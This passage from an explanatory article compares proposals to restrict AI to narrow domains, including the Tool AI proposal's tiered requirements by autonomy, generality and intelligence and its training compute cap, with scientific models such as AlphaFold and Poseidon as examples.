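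Restricting breadth is an imprecise way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A one-science rule would let a biology developer train on every known virus, but would forbid a mostly harmless model of molecules and metal surfaces. A virology model could help someone design a weapon even if it had no goals and no data from other sciences. Leaving out the dangerous subject, or confining it to parts of the model that developers can remove, addresses that risk more directly and may preserve more of the benefit of broad training.

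### What would the proposals forbid?

Definitions of narrow AI differ in whether they apply to a model's data or to the task it performs. Bengio and colleagues (2025) mention two ways to make an agent narrow. Developers can train it on a limited dataset for a specific task, which would satisfy the one-dataset rule, or distil it from a generalist by training it to reproduce the broader model's answers on that task. The finished agent is narrow either way, but distillation requires someone to train a generalist first. All three rules in the example would forbid that if they applied to every model used to make the agent.

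The full Tool AI proposal defines a narrow system as one designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. It sets stricter requirements for systems that are strong in more of three traits: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
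| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and a way to shut the system down |
| Above a cap on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The proposal gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as an example of a system strong in intelligence but not in generality. UMA was trained on molecules, crystals and catalysts, but it only predicts energies and forces, so it would probably count as narrow too. The proposal would therefore allow models to span several sciences with few extra requirements. A model like Intern-S1-Pro, which also handles general text and uses software, would probably face registration and audits, but not a ban unless it exceeded the cap.

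The cap is 10²⁷ calculations for training, with a separate limit on how fast a model runs. A model's total includes the training of any model it was fine-tuned or distilled from, so developers couldn't get around the cap by training an enormous generalist and releasing only a narrow copy.

Positive transfer could still move a scientific model into a stricter category. The proposal judges generality partly by whether a system can do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and by how well it learns new ones. Poseidon, for example, learned new tasks from very few examples, even some with unfamiliar equations. Regulators would have to decide whether that makes a physics simulator general, even though it can't read text or take actions.
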